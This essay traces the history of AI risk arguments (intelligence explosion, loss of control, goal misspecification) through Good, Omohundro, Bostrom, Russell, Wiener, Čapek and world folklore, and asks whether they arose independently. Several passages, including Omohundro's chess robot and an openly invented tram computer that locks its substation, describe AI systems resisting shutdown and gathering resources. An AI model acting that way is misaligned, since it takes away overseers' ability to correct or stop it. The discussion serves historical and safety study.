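# Did AI Risk Ideas Arise Independently Outside the English-Speaking World?

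## What are the core AI risk arguments, and what counts as finding them independently?

AI risk arguments hold that machines more capable than people could do great and perhaps irreversible harm. The gravest concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Histories of the subject usually focus on British and American authors, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the mid-twentieth century to current researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems' goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. But writers in Poland, the Soviet Union, West Germany, Switzerland, Japan and China have also written about machines that surpass their makers, some of them decades ago. They may have reached these ideas independently, by reading English-language authors, or by drawing on the same older books. Which of these happened is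 a historical question, but it has some bearing on how much weight the arguments deserve.

The idea that machines are dangerous is too vague to trace from one author to another. The modern case for AI risk consists of three narrower claims, and an author can hold any one of them without the others.

### Three separate claims

One claim is that machines may come to exceed human intelligence. The extreme case is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. The simplest reason to expect it is that nothing known about matter makes the human brain the upper limit on intelligence. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) asked what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms a brain, and pointed to the advantages computers already have in speed, memory and bandwidth.

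A stronger version of the argument adds self-improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is its standard statement. Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This reasoning assumes, but does not show, that each gain in ability more than offsets the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Someone who doubts the explosion can still accept that machines will slowly surpass people.

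Another claim concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system. Its older form argues by analogy that, since human intelligence gives people power over other species, people who build something more intelligent must somehow keep power over it forever. The analogy gives reason for unease but doesn't explain why a machine would resist. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) explained this with the example of a robot that only plays chess and chooses whatever actions lead to the most chess. Because it can't play without power, actions that let someone unplug it score very badly by its own measure, so it acts to prevent them, although nobody gave it a fear of death. Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold. If rewriting its own code would serve its goal and the designers block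 access to the code, the robot has one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to run the altered program.

The remaining claim is about goal misspecification, in which people give a machine a goal that differs from what they want, so that achieving it does harm. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people supply an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Outside board games and laboratories, people can hardly ever write down everything they care about. A competent optimiser will sacrifice whatever they left out whenever doing so helps achieve the stated objective, and a more competent one can go further. The machine needs no malice or consciousness to do this. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Russell gave the example of sending someone for coffee. A person knows not to kill anyone or empty your bank account to get it, but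 a machine built on the standard model has only the goal of getting the coffee.

Each of these claims can be true without the others, so an author who describes one danger has not necessarily described the rest. A superintelligent machine could in principle obey every correction. A system far below human level can pursue a bad goal. Russell gives a present-day example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where recommendation algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable, although nobody asked them to. People could also lose control of machines that have no goals, by coming to depend on them.

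### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

The result of Omohundro's robot example does not depend on chess. Suppose the robot expects to play V more games if it stays on, and some action would cut the chance of shutdown by δ but mean playing c fewer games. A robot that cares only about how many games it plays takes that action whenever δV is greater than c. The inequality is the same if V counts paperclips or digits of pi. Extra money, energy or computing power raises V for nearly any goal, so the same reasoning favours gathering resources.

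The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this pattern instrumental convergence: some intermediate goals help achieve such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: preserving themselves, keeping their present goals intact, improving their own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it had really made 32.

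Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis counters the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be wise enough to want something better than paperclips. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and have no interest in human welfare. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes moral understanding will find this definition too narrow, but Bostrom replies that intelligence in the narrow sense is what matters for predicting what a system will do.

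Bostrom describes several limits to the convergence. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular body. An agent among rivals of equal power may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. Omohundro also allowed for unusual cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for instance to make a threat of retaliation believable.

The most instructive exception is a robot that is unsure what a person wants. Russell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such a robot can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose the robot has a plan whose value to the person, u, it does not know. Acting at once yields the average of u, and switching itself off yields zero. If the robot waits, and the person allows the plan only when u is positive, the robot gets the average of u with every negative value replaced by zero, which is never worse than either alternative.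 With a plan equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, acting yields 2 on average and waiting yields 5. A robot certain of u gains nothing by waiting. The result assumes that the person judges u correctly, and Russell concedes that people often act against their own preferences. Still, it shows that much of the shutdown argument's force comes from assuming that the machine has a fixed goal it does not question.

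### The English-language line

To judge what a Polish or Soviet author added, we need to know what was available in English and when. The usual starting point is the English writer Samuel Butler, who sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler applied evolution to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be treated well, since the machines would need them for maintenance and reproduction. Butler still called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this had become impossible, human servitude had already begun. The letter therefore describes machines surpassing humans, and humans losing control by coming to depend on them. It does not discuss badly stated goals, and its machines have no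 wants. Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that the piece went into the 1872 novel *Erewhon* as "Book of the Machines".

Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture in Manchester when he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. In a BBC talk that year, which the Turing archive lists as *Can digital computers think?* and dates to 15 May, he considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He did not suggest in that talk that the machines might have a reason to prevent this. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) in 1948, was also publishing warnings in these years.

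Good had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, so the two were certainly in contact, but that does not prove that the idea of the explosion passed between them. In his 1965 article, Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, which implies that fiction writers had already made it. Fiction was still supplying examples in 1991, when the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association published *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* asks how people could control such a machine and uses the example of *Colossus*, a novel about a computer in charge of American nuclear weapons.

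Omohundro's 2008 lecture described a general mechanism that would lead AI systems to resist shutdown. Russell later summarised this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Bostrom, who credits Omohundro with pioneering papers on the subject, brought the argument to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) treated fixed objectives as the central problem and proposed machines that stay uncertain about human preferences.

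"English-language" describes where these authors published and whom they argued with, not where they were born (Bostrom, for example, is Swedish). Most of them also read earlier authors in the group. Turing read Butler, Bostrom read Omohundro, and Russell cites Turing, Butler and Bostrom, so very little of their work would pass a strict test of independence.

### Four grades of independence

Independent origin means a thinker reaches an idea without direct or indirect contact with others who held it. Its opposite is diffusion, the spread of an idea by reading, translation, teaching or personal contact. Many cases fall between the two, often because two thinkers used the same earlier work (a common source). Cases can be sorted into four grades, ranging from independent origin to diffusion.

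| Grade | What the thinker did | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Reached the claim without contact with anyone who held it | No plausible route by reading, teaching or acquaintance |
| Own elaboration of a common source | Began from a work that English-language authors also used, and reasoned onward | Use of the shared work, plus steps absent from it |
| Import with adaptation | Took the claim from an English-language text and changed its premises, cases or conclusion | A route to the text, plus real differences |
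| Plain import | Restated the claim | A route to the text and no new step |

A common source can lead people to the same argument even if it doesn't mention dangerous machines. Butler began from Darwin, whom people read around the world. Omohundro and Russell both build on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. In this theory, a rational agent picks the action with the best average outcome. Anyone who knew the theory could, with some imagination, come up with the chess robot.

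Each claim gets its own grade, because an author may have borrowed the idea of an intelligence explosion but worked out goal misspecification independently. Five kinds of evidence help determine each grade.

Judging independence starts with dating the ideas, and publication dates can be misleading. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* credits Good's 1965 passage with first pointing out what happens when machines boost their own intelligence. But flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a drafting note that traces the article to talks in October 1962 and January 1963, with a first draft in April 1963. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) already included the "explosion", a choice between Utopia and extermination, and the advice to give machines the aim of serving people. A foreign author who published the idea in 1964 would therefore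 seem to precede Good by a year, but would actually follow him by five. Whether that author could have seen the 1959 report is a separate question.

Citations are weak evidence of influence. The historian Quentin Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, pointed out that writers may name a predecessor to borrow prestige or to hide a less respectable source, and may know the predecessor's work only second-hand. A missing citation is even weaker evidence of independence. Records of translation and travel can supply some of the missing evidence, such as when a book appeared in a language the author read, which library held it, and who went to which conference.

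Resemblance between texts is tempting evidence of influence, but it is easy to misuse. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, describes a dispute over the sources of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek compared its articles with American bills of rights and concluded that the French had drawn on them, while the French scholar Émile Boutmy matched it with Rousseau. Both compared wording, and each favoured his own nation's ancestry. Later research found that the Declaration was a compromise among many sources. Odd details are better evidence than general likeness. Two authors may independently imagine a machine with a pointless goal, but if both have it counting the grains of sand on Boracay, as Bostrom does, one has almost certainly read the other.

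The last test is whether a text contains the mechanism or only the theme. A story in which a robot rebels has the theme. It also has the mechanism if it explains why, as when a chess-playing robot blocks its off switch because being shut down would stop it from playing. Readers who know the modern argument easily supply the missing steps. Russell, for example, believes that Turing was thinking of machines that pursue fixed, misaligned objectives, but the sentences he quotes from Turing's Manchester lecture don't mention objectives.

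None of this yields proof. Skinner later asked historians to show that the borrower knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere and could not have reached it alone. Hardly any case meets the last condition. Hyrkkänen goes further in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, arguing that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. Contact is no easier to disprove, so "no contact" can only mean that people have looked in the likely places and found none.

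An invented case illustrates the tests. In 1968, Ilona Varga, an engineer in Budapest, publishes an essay in Hungarian about a city that puts a computer in charge of its trams and orders it to keep them punctual. The computer stops opening the doors because boarding passengers cause delays. When staff go to cut the current, they find that the computer has locked the substation, since trams without current run late. In the essay's last line, the computer has begun to design its replacement, which will design another.

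Varga cites only Wiener, whose book her institute has held in translation since 1961. Good's article has no Hungarian translation, and she never travelled west. She gives reasons for both the doors and the substation, so both count as mechanism. If Wiener's book warns about machines that follow orders literally but doesn't discuss trams or substations, they rank as her own elaboration of a common source. Her closing line, about the replacement machine, looks like a case of no contact, though a single line is weak evidence. Then an archivist finds her 1967 notebook, which has a page of notes on Good's article, brought back from Vienna by a colleague. The closing line drops to plain import. The doors and the substation keep their grade, because Good's article explains neither how a badly worded order does harm nor why a machine would protect its own power supply.

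## Did older stories from many cultures already contain the worry?

Long before computers existed, people told stories about servants that would not stop and wishes that ruined the people who made them. An engineer in Moscow or a novelist in Tokyo could know such stories without reading English, which makes them a possible common source for later warnings about machines. Norbert Wiener drew on several of these stories. How much they could have contributed to later warnings depends on whether they contain the mechanisms behind the modern arguments or only the theme that power is dangerous.

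### Servants that do not stop

The oldest known version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice is in Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a Greek satire of the second century CE that A. M. Harmon translated in 1921. A man named Eucrates recalls travelling in Egypt with a magician, Pancrates. Whenever they stopped for the night, Pancrates would dress up a broom or a pestle, say a spell over it, and have it draw water, buy provisions and cook. Eucrates hid and overheard the spell. The next day, while Pancrates was out, he tried it on the pestle and told it to carry water. When it had filled one jar he ordered it to stop, but it kept going until the house flooded. He cut it in two with an axe, and then both halves carried water. Pancrates came back, turned them into wood again and left Eucrates for good. Eucrates admits that he could still start the pestle but not stop it. Lucian means the story as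 a joke about liars, and his narrator doesn't believe it.

Eucrates gave a command with no stopping rule. He wanted a certain amount of water, and any more made him worse off, but he never specified the amount. The pestle does harm by doing what he asked, without malice, so the tale contains a simple form of goal misspecification. It also contains loss of control, since shouting has no effect and using the axe doubles the flow. But the pestle has no reason to resist him. It never dodges the axe, whereas Omohundro's chess-playing robot would have acted beforehand to keep him from using it. The pestle is also oddly stupid for a servant that can shop and cook.

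Goethe turned the story into a ballad, *Der Zauberlehrling*, in 1797. In his version the apprentice enchants a broom and forgets the word that would stop it. He cries out that he cannot get rid of the spirits he summoned, a line Germans still quote about anything that has got out of control. The old sorcerer comes home, sends the broom to its corner and says that calling up spirits is a job for the master. That ending makes the poem a warning against amateurs. The modern argument is bleaker, because it concerns machines that no living expert knows how to stop. But a German engineer who wrote about a machine nobody could switch off could have taken the image from Goethe, without needing Wiener or Good.

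Tales of a magic mill also involve someone who starts a device he can't stop. In the Norwegian "Why the Sea Is Salt", which Peter Christen Asbjørnsen and Jørgen Moe published in the 1840s, a poor man acquires a hand-mill that grinds out whatever its owner wants, and he learns how to stop it. His rich brother buys the mill without learning this and floods the fields with herring and broth. Later a skipper takes it to sea and orders salt. He can't stop it either, and the ship sinks with the mill still grinding. In a Japanese tale, *Shiofuki usu* ("the salt-spouting mill"), the owner turns a little millstone to the right to get what he wants and to the left to make it stop. His greedy brother, who has seen only how to start it, steals the mill, rows out to sea, asks for salt and drowns.

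The thirteenth-century Icelandic writer Snorri Sturluson recorded an older Norse version in which the mill has workers. Two enslaved giantesses grind out gold for King Frodi, who hardly lets them rest, until they grind out an army that kills him. The sea-king Mysing then carries them off on his ship and orders them to grind salt. At midnight they ask him whether he has enough. He tells them to keep grinding, and the ship sinks. Here the servants do check with their master, as Russell's uncertain robot would, but it doesn't help because the master judges badly.

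### Wishes granted to the letter

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers King Midas any gift he likes, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Bacchus is sorry about the choice but grants the wish as stated. Midas's bread and wine turn to gold too, and he begs to be rid of the gift. Russell often uses Midas to explain goal misspecification, and the central point carries over because Midas named one thing he valued and forgot that he also needed to eat. But the golden touch is only a reflex. Nothing in the story is looking for ways to make more gold, so Bacchus can tell Midas to wash the gift off in a river. A capable machine with the goal of making gold would have a reason to stop him from doing that.

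In "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, the danger lies in how a wish is granted. Mr White wishes on the paw for two hundred pounds. The next day factory machinery kills his son, and the son's employer pays exactly that sum in compensation. White's wish did not rule out any way of getting the money, just as an order to fetch coffee does not rule out robbery. But the holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to teach people that they interfere with fate at their peril, so the paw seems to grant wishes in ways that hurt. A badly specified machine would have no goal concerning White's son, and might have obtained the money without harming anyone.

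The most elaborate example is Indian. In the *Bhagavata Purana*, a Sanskrit scripture that scholars usually date to the later first millennium CE, the demon king Hiranyakashipu wants to escape death. He practises austerities so fierce that they scorch the universe, and the creator god Brahma agrees to grant him a boon. Tagare's 1950 translation, *The Bhagavata Purana*, gives his exact terms. He lists the circumstances in which he must not die, rather than asking simply never to die. The god Vishnu later bursts out of a pillar as Narasimha, half man and half lion, and kills him in a way that the list does not cover. Vedapath's *Nṛsiṁhadeva Appears from the Pillar and Slays Hiraṇyakaśipu* supplies most of the details in the right-hand column.

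| What Hiranyakashipu excluded | How he died |
|---|---|
| Death indoors or outdoors | In a doorway |
| Death on the earth or in the sky | On Vishnu's lap |
| Death by man or beast | By a form that was neither |
| Death by weapons | By nails |
| Death by day or by night | At twilight, in many retellings |
| Death by any being Brahma created | By Vishnu, whom Brahma did not create |

The verse that describes the killing doesn't mention the time of day. The retellings by UCLA and the Royal Collection Trust add that it happened at twilight or sunset, which completes the pattern. Hiranyakashipu also excluded death at the hands of gods, and Vishnu can kill him only because the story places Vishnu above the gods.

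Hiranyakashipu's list works like a formal specification. Any possible death has a place, time, killer and means, and each condition rules out two values for one of these, such as "indoors" and "outdoors" for place. A death is allowed only if it avoids every value on the list. If "outdoors" meant "not indoors", no place would remain and he could never die, however careless the rest of the list was. He needed only one pair of terms that covered every case, but he had none, because ordinary words like these have vague borders, and a doorway can count as neither indoors nor outdoors. Adding more conditions of the same kind made Vishnu's search harder but not impossible.

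In the devotional commentary that Vaniquotes' *Hiranyakasipu had taken a benediction from Lord Brahma* reproduces, Vishnu kills Hiranyakashipu with his nails in order to keep Brahma's promise, since nails are not weapons and are neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. The story therefore shows clearly how something can satisfy every term of a request and still defeat its purpose. It is a less exact match for goal misspecification, because Vishnu sets out to kill Hiranyakashipu and treats the list of protections as an obstacle. The modern argument doesn't require an enemy, because a system that pursues a harmless-looking goal and treats its makers' prohibitions as the only limits may also find a gap in them.

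Another demon in the same scripture illustrates a different problem, because he uses the power he is given against the god who gave it. Most Indians know him as Bhasmasura, though the *Bhagavata Purana* calls him Vrika. He asks the god Shiva for the power to kill anyone on whose head he lays his palm. In Tagare's translation, Shiva is dismayed for a moment, then laughs and agrees. Vrika, who wants Shiva's wife, decides to test the gift on Shiva and chases him across the earth and the heavens, while the other gods stand by, not knowing what to do. Vishnu then appears as a polite young student, suggests that Shiva's promises are worthless, and persuades Vrika to check by touching his own head, which kills him.

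Vrika gets the boon he asked for, and Shiva knows what he is granting. Shiva's mistake is to grant a power that he cannot take back and that also works on him. Both this story and "The Fisherman and the Jinni" in the *Thousand and One Nights* describe loss of control without goal misspecification. King Solomon shuts the jinni in a jar, where the jinni at first swears to enrich whoever frees him. After centuries of waiting, he swears to kill his rescuer instead. The fisherman who opens the jar survives by saying he doubts that so large a spirit could fit inside, and the jinni climbs back in to prove that he can. Vrika and the jinni both lose because they are easy to fool, and people could not count on fooling a superintelligent machine.

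### How folklorists detect borrowing

Folklorists have argued about why distant countries tell similar tales since 1859, when the German Sanskrit scholar Theodor Benfey published a translation of the *Panchatantra*, a collection of Indian animal fables. Benfey held that many European tales came from Buddhist India, largely through written translations. The French medievalist Joseph Bédier replied in 1893 that many plots are so simple that anyone could invent them, and that searching for where they began is pointless. Édouard Chavannes, who translated hundreds of tales from the Chinese Buddhist canon, was almost as doubtful about tracing them. Begus (2020) quotes his view that the mass of tales cannot be arranged in family trees, and that scholars must give up hope of knowing how they spread across the world.

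The Finnish scholars Kaarle Krohn and Antti Aarne tried to make family trees of tales anyway. They collected every recorded version of a tale, noted its date and place, and split the plot into small details to see which ones spread together. Aarne's catalogue of tale types, which later scholars extended, lists the magic mill as type 565. Here too, odd details are the best evidence that stories are related. Any story about a machine without a stopping rule must end in too much of something, so a shared flood is little evidence of a common origin. Stories that share a greedy brother, a boat, salt and an explanation of why the sea is salty are much more likely to be related.

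Suppose a story has four such details, and a teller could plausibly have filled in each one in five ways. Two tellers working separately would agree on all four about once in 625 cases. A scholar who compares 10,000 pairs of stories should therefore expect about 16 such matches by chance, and more if some details tend to suggest others. A striking match is good evidence if there was already a reason to compare the two stories, but weaker evidence if someone found it by searching the world's folklore.

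By this test the Norwegian and Japanese mills probably share an ancestor. The date the tale reached Japan is harder to determine, because collectors wrote down many of the Japanese versions in the twentieth century, when European fairy tales had been on sale in Japanese for decades. The link between Lucian and Goethe is much more secure, since German readers could read Lucian in translation and in both stories chopping the enchanted object in half with an axe produces two of them.

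The *Bhagavata Purana* almost certainly inherited the trick used to kill Hiranyakashipu from an older Sanskrit tradition. In an earlier text, the god Indra promises the demon Namuci not to kill him by day or night, or with anything wet or dry, then kills him with foam at twilight. The medieval Welsh hero Lleu similarly cannot be killed indoors or outdoors, on horseback or on foot, and his enemy strikes him as he stands on a riverbank under a thatched roof, with one foot on a bathtub and the other on a goat. The Welsh and Indian stories share a logical form but almost none of the details. Separate invention, or a very distant common ancestor, would explain that better than recent borrowing.

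### Mechanical men in China and India

The best-known early Chinese story of an artificial person is in the *Liezi*, which The World of Chinese (2025) describes as a Daoist classic of the third century. A craftsman named Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a figure that walks, sings and dances so well that the king takes it for a man. At the end of the show it winks at the king's concubines. The king is about to have Yan Shi executed, so Yan Shi takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. It has a full set of artificial organs. When the king has the heart removed, the figure cannot speak. Without the liver it cannot see, and without the kidneys it cannot walk. The king is delighted, and wonders whether human skill can equal the Creator's.

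The tale is set in the reign of King Mu, in the tenth century BCE, so popular accounts sometimes present it as three thousand years old. The Chinese Indologist Ji Xianlin argued in the late 1940s that it came from India. A collection of stories about the Buddha's earlier lives, which the monk Dharmaraksha translated into Chinese in 285 CE, includes a craftsman who makes a wooden man and passes it off as his son. The wooden man winks at the queen, and the king orders its death. The craftsman pleads for his "son", then asks to carry out the sentence himself, pulls a peg from its shoulder and lets it fall to pieces. Both tales include the wink, the jealous king and the dismantling, and two authors are unlikely to have combined those details by accident.

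Ji used the borrowing to argue that the *Liezi* could not be older than 285. Scholars have other grounds for placing the present text around 300, so using its date as evidence for the direction of borrowing is not circular. The Buddhist story also has related versions outside China. One is in Tocharian, an extinct language of the Central Asian oases, and belongs to a collection called the *Puṇyavanta Jātaka*. Begus argues that this tale began as ordinary folklore and that Buddhists later made it sacred, so its first teller may not have been a Buddhist. The Chinese version fits the category of import with adaptation described earlier, because its author replaced the single peg with links from Chinese medicine between heart and speech, liver and sight, and kidneys and legs.

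The story that the *Liezi* imported is not a warning about machines, however. The automaton's wink is rude, but it endangers only its maker. The king fears that Yan Shi has tricked him with a real man, and his fear disappears once he learns that the figure is artificial. In other Buddhist stories, people also use machines to deceive. *Oneself as Another*, an article on mechanical figures in Buddhist literature, retells one in which a minister of the future emperor Ashoka puts a dummy Ashoka on an artificial elephant behind a hidden pit of burning coals. Ashoka's rival charges at it and falls into the pit.

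The mechanical guards of the Buddha's relics come closer to the modern worry. The fullest version of their story is in the *Lokapannatti*, a Pali work on cosmology from Burma, probably of the eleventh or twelfth century. Adrienne Mayor, the historian who wrote *Gods and Robots*, summarises it in *Robots guarded Buddha's relics in a legend of ancient India*, published in The Conversation. Robot makers live in Roma-visaya, the Greek and Roman world, where their machines farm, trade and execute criminals. The makers are forbidden to leave or reveal how the robots are made, and killer robots hunt down any who do. A young Indian is reborn there, marries a master robot maker's daughter and steals the plans. Knowing that the robots will catch him, he sews the drawings into his thigh and tells his son to take his body back to India. The son recovers the plans and builds robot warriors for King Ajatasattu,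 who sets them to guard the relics in an underground chamber.

The guards are still there two centuries later, when Ashoka opens the chamber to spread the relics across his empire. A prophecy had said that they would stay on duty until a king came to distribute the relics. But the machines cannot recognise him, so they fight him as they would any thief. In one version a god shoots out the bolts that hold them together, and in another the engineer's son explains how to disable them. Ashoka then takes command of them.

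The sword-bearing guards always obey, but like the pestle, they keep carrying out an order after its purpose has lapsed. The assassins of Roma-visaya also obey, enforcing a rule of secrecy against the people who know how to build them. Neither group has aims of its own, and the danger ends when someone finds the right bolt.

The Roman part of the story looks like a late addition. *Asoka and the Buddha-Relics* (Rhys Davids, 1901) puts the surviving accounts in order of date. In the oldest, the Buddha's followers simply divide the relics and bury them. The underground chamber first appears in a fifth-century CE commentary by the monk Buddhaghosa, where Vissakamma, the craftsman of the gods, builds it. Rhys Davids doesn't mention machines. But *Two terms* (Karashima, 2016), a message to a mailing list for Indologists, quotes a later explanatory note on the same commentary, and the note discusses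 a "contraption" with wooden figures. Buddhaghosa's account therefore probably already had the guards. Karashima also quotes a medieval chronicle in which Vissakamma makes the figures and Rome plays no part. These figures carry crystal-coloured swords and whirl as fast as the wind, all joined to a single pin.

Mayor nevertheless suspects that the Roman story is old. Greek ambassadors lived in Pataliputta, Ashoka's capital, around 300 BCE, and Ashoka exchanged envoys with Ptolemy II of Egypt, who had paraded moving statues through Alexandria. The story could have begun through these contacts, but no surviving text confirms it, and Mayor acknowledges that most scholars place the legend in the Middle Ages. A medieval origin would fit the account of the historian Daud Ali (2013), who describes techniques for building automata that circulated between the eastern Mediterranean and South Asia around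 the year 1000, close to the probable date of the *Lokapannatti*. Whichever date is right, the story's tellers believed that dangerous machines were a foreign technology.

### The robot revolt from Prague

None of these stories has artificial servants that surpass people and replace them. The most influential source for that plot is *R.U.R.* ("Rossum's Universal Robots"), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. He published it in Prague in 1920, and the National Theatre there staged it the following January. His brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from *robota*, the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. A factory grows them and sells them as cheap workers, and governments soon buy them as soldiers. People stop working, and then stop having children. The robots organise, declare humanity a parasite and kill everyone except one builder, whom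 they spare because he works with his hands.

Čapek's play R.U.R. contains two of the modern claims. Radius, a leader of the revolt, has a larger brain than any human, and people lose control partly because they have come to depend on their machines, as Butler had predicted. The play does not include goal misspecification, in which machines cause harm by carrying out their orders too well. Its robots rebel because a scientist at the factory has altered some of them to be more like people, and they come to resent humans and want to be masters. Radius tells the humans they can send him to the crushing mill because he will not work for them, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would try to avoid being destroyed. The revolt also defeats itself, because the robots cannot reproduce, the secret of making them has burned, and they have killed the people who might have recovered it. Čapek was writing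 three years after the Russian Revolution, and his robots behave like an oppressed class.

Some fifteen years after writing his robot play, Čapek wrote that he had noticed only after finishing it that it was a modern version of the golem story. He described a robot as a golem made in a factory. In the Prague legend, Rabbi Loew brings a clay servant to life, and in some tellings he forgets to take out the holy name that animates it, and it runs wild. If Čapek remembered correctly, a writer can build on a shared story without knowing it, and so leave it out of an honest list of influences.

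Čapek's play spread quickly. The Theatre Guild staged Paul Selver's English translation in New York in October 1922, and the play opened in London in 1923. Uga Itsuo's Japanese version, *Jinzō ningen* ("artificial human"), also appeared in 1923, and the Tsukiji Little Theatre in Tokyo staged the play the next year. Both the word "robot" and the best-known form of the robot revolt came into English from a Czech writer, more than forty years before Good's article on the intelligence explosion. After the mid-1920s, an American or Japanese author who imagined factory-made workers overthrowing their makers could easily have got the idea from Čapek, directly or indirectly.

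## How far did Norbert Wiener's warnings travel?

By the early 1960s Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had turned several of the old wish stories into an argument about real machines. His books appeared in French, German, Japanese and Russian within ten years of the first one. A writer in any of those languages who said that machines do what people ask for rather than what people mean could therefore have got the idea from Wiener, directly or at second hand.

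### Feedback and the first warnings

Wiener's main subject was feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and uses that measurement to choose its next action. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with its setting and adjusts the heating. Suppose each adjustment moves the temperature toward the setting by k times the gap between them. If the room is four degrees too cold and k is 0.5, the gap shrinks to two degrees, then one. If k is 2.5, the room becomes six degrees too hot, then nine degrees too cold, and so on in growing swings that engineers call hunting.

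Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, treated animals and machines as examples of the same process. He and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth had studied rhythmic twitching in cats' leg muscles, using methods engineers had developed for machinery that "hunts", or oscillates. They calculated a rate of about 13.9 twitches a second, and most observed rates fell between 12 and 17.

In the book's introduction, dated November 1947, Wiener wrote that computers could run factories without workers, and that this made Butler's rule of the machines a literal problem. The danger he described was mostly economic. He expected the second industrial revolution to devalue the human brain, at least for routine decisions, as the first had devalued the human arm, until the average person had nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He had taken this warning to American trade union officials, who were sympathetic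 but could do little. He thought suppressing the research would only leave it to the least responsible engineers, and he saw a "very slight hope" that the good would outweigh the harm. The introduction doesn't mention machines with badly chosen goals or machines that people cannot switch off.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, came closer to the modern argument. He wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw, because it carries out its instructions literally. A machine that can learn is more like the jinni in the bottle, since nothing obliges it to make decisions that people would accept. The book also misstates the sum wished for in "The Monkey's Paw" as a hundred pounds instead of two hundred, so a later author who repeats the mistake has probably read Wiener.

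### How the wish tales became an argument

Wiener's later warnings rely heavily on a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. The program scored each legal move by features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, gave each feature a weight, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games, and changed the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

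In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used the program to attack the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. He argued that people control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, which works only if they understand what is happening in time to act. A machine that works much faster than they do may finish before they understand, and a learning machine is harder to follow because its designers no longer know how it reaches its conclusions. When nobody can correct the machine along the way, everything depends on the instructions it had at the start, so he concluded that people had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

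Wiener pointed out that patients with ataxia can have healthy muscles and still fall over, because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. Someone with a hand on a machine's off switch may similarly lack the information needed to know when to use it. He also described a bottle factory run solely to maximize production. Its owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

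The tales already contained literal obedience, but what stopped the wisher from putting things right afterwards was a forgotten spell or a limit of three wishes. Wiener added a reason that doesn't depend on either. His most serious example was a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, since getting enough experience of real nuclear war would probably leave nobody alive. If the scoring rules left out national survival, the machine could get a winning score while destroying its own country.

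In a new chapter of the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener took up the objection that people can always turn a machine off. He replied that they must first know that the danger point has come, and that having built the machine doesn't guarantee they will. He also dropped the contrast he had drawn in 1950 and now counted learning machines as literal-minded too, since they learn to do well by whatever measure of success someone has given them. This is nearly the modern idea of goal misspecification. The same chapter discusses machines that copy themselves, but not machines that design better machines, so it lacks Good's intelligence explosion.

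In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener argued that fail-safe devices protect only against dangers that someone has already recognised, and that a remote danger of human extinction may not be among them. The book also criticises "gadget worshipers", who like machines partly because they can blame bad decisions on them. As a partial remedy, Wiener wanted human experts to keep checking the work of machines that translate or diagnose illness. When an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said the danger was real and came essentially from intellectual laziness.

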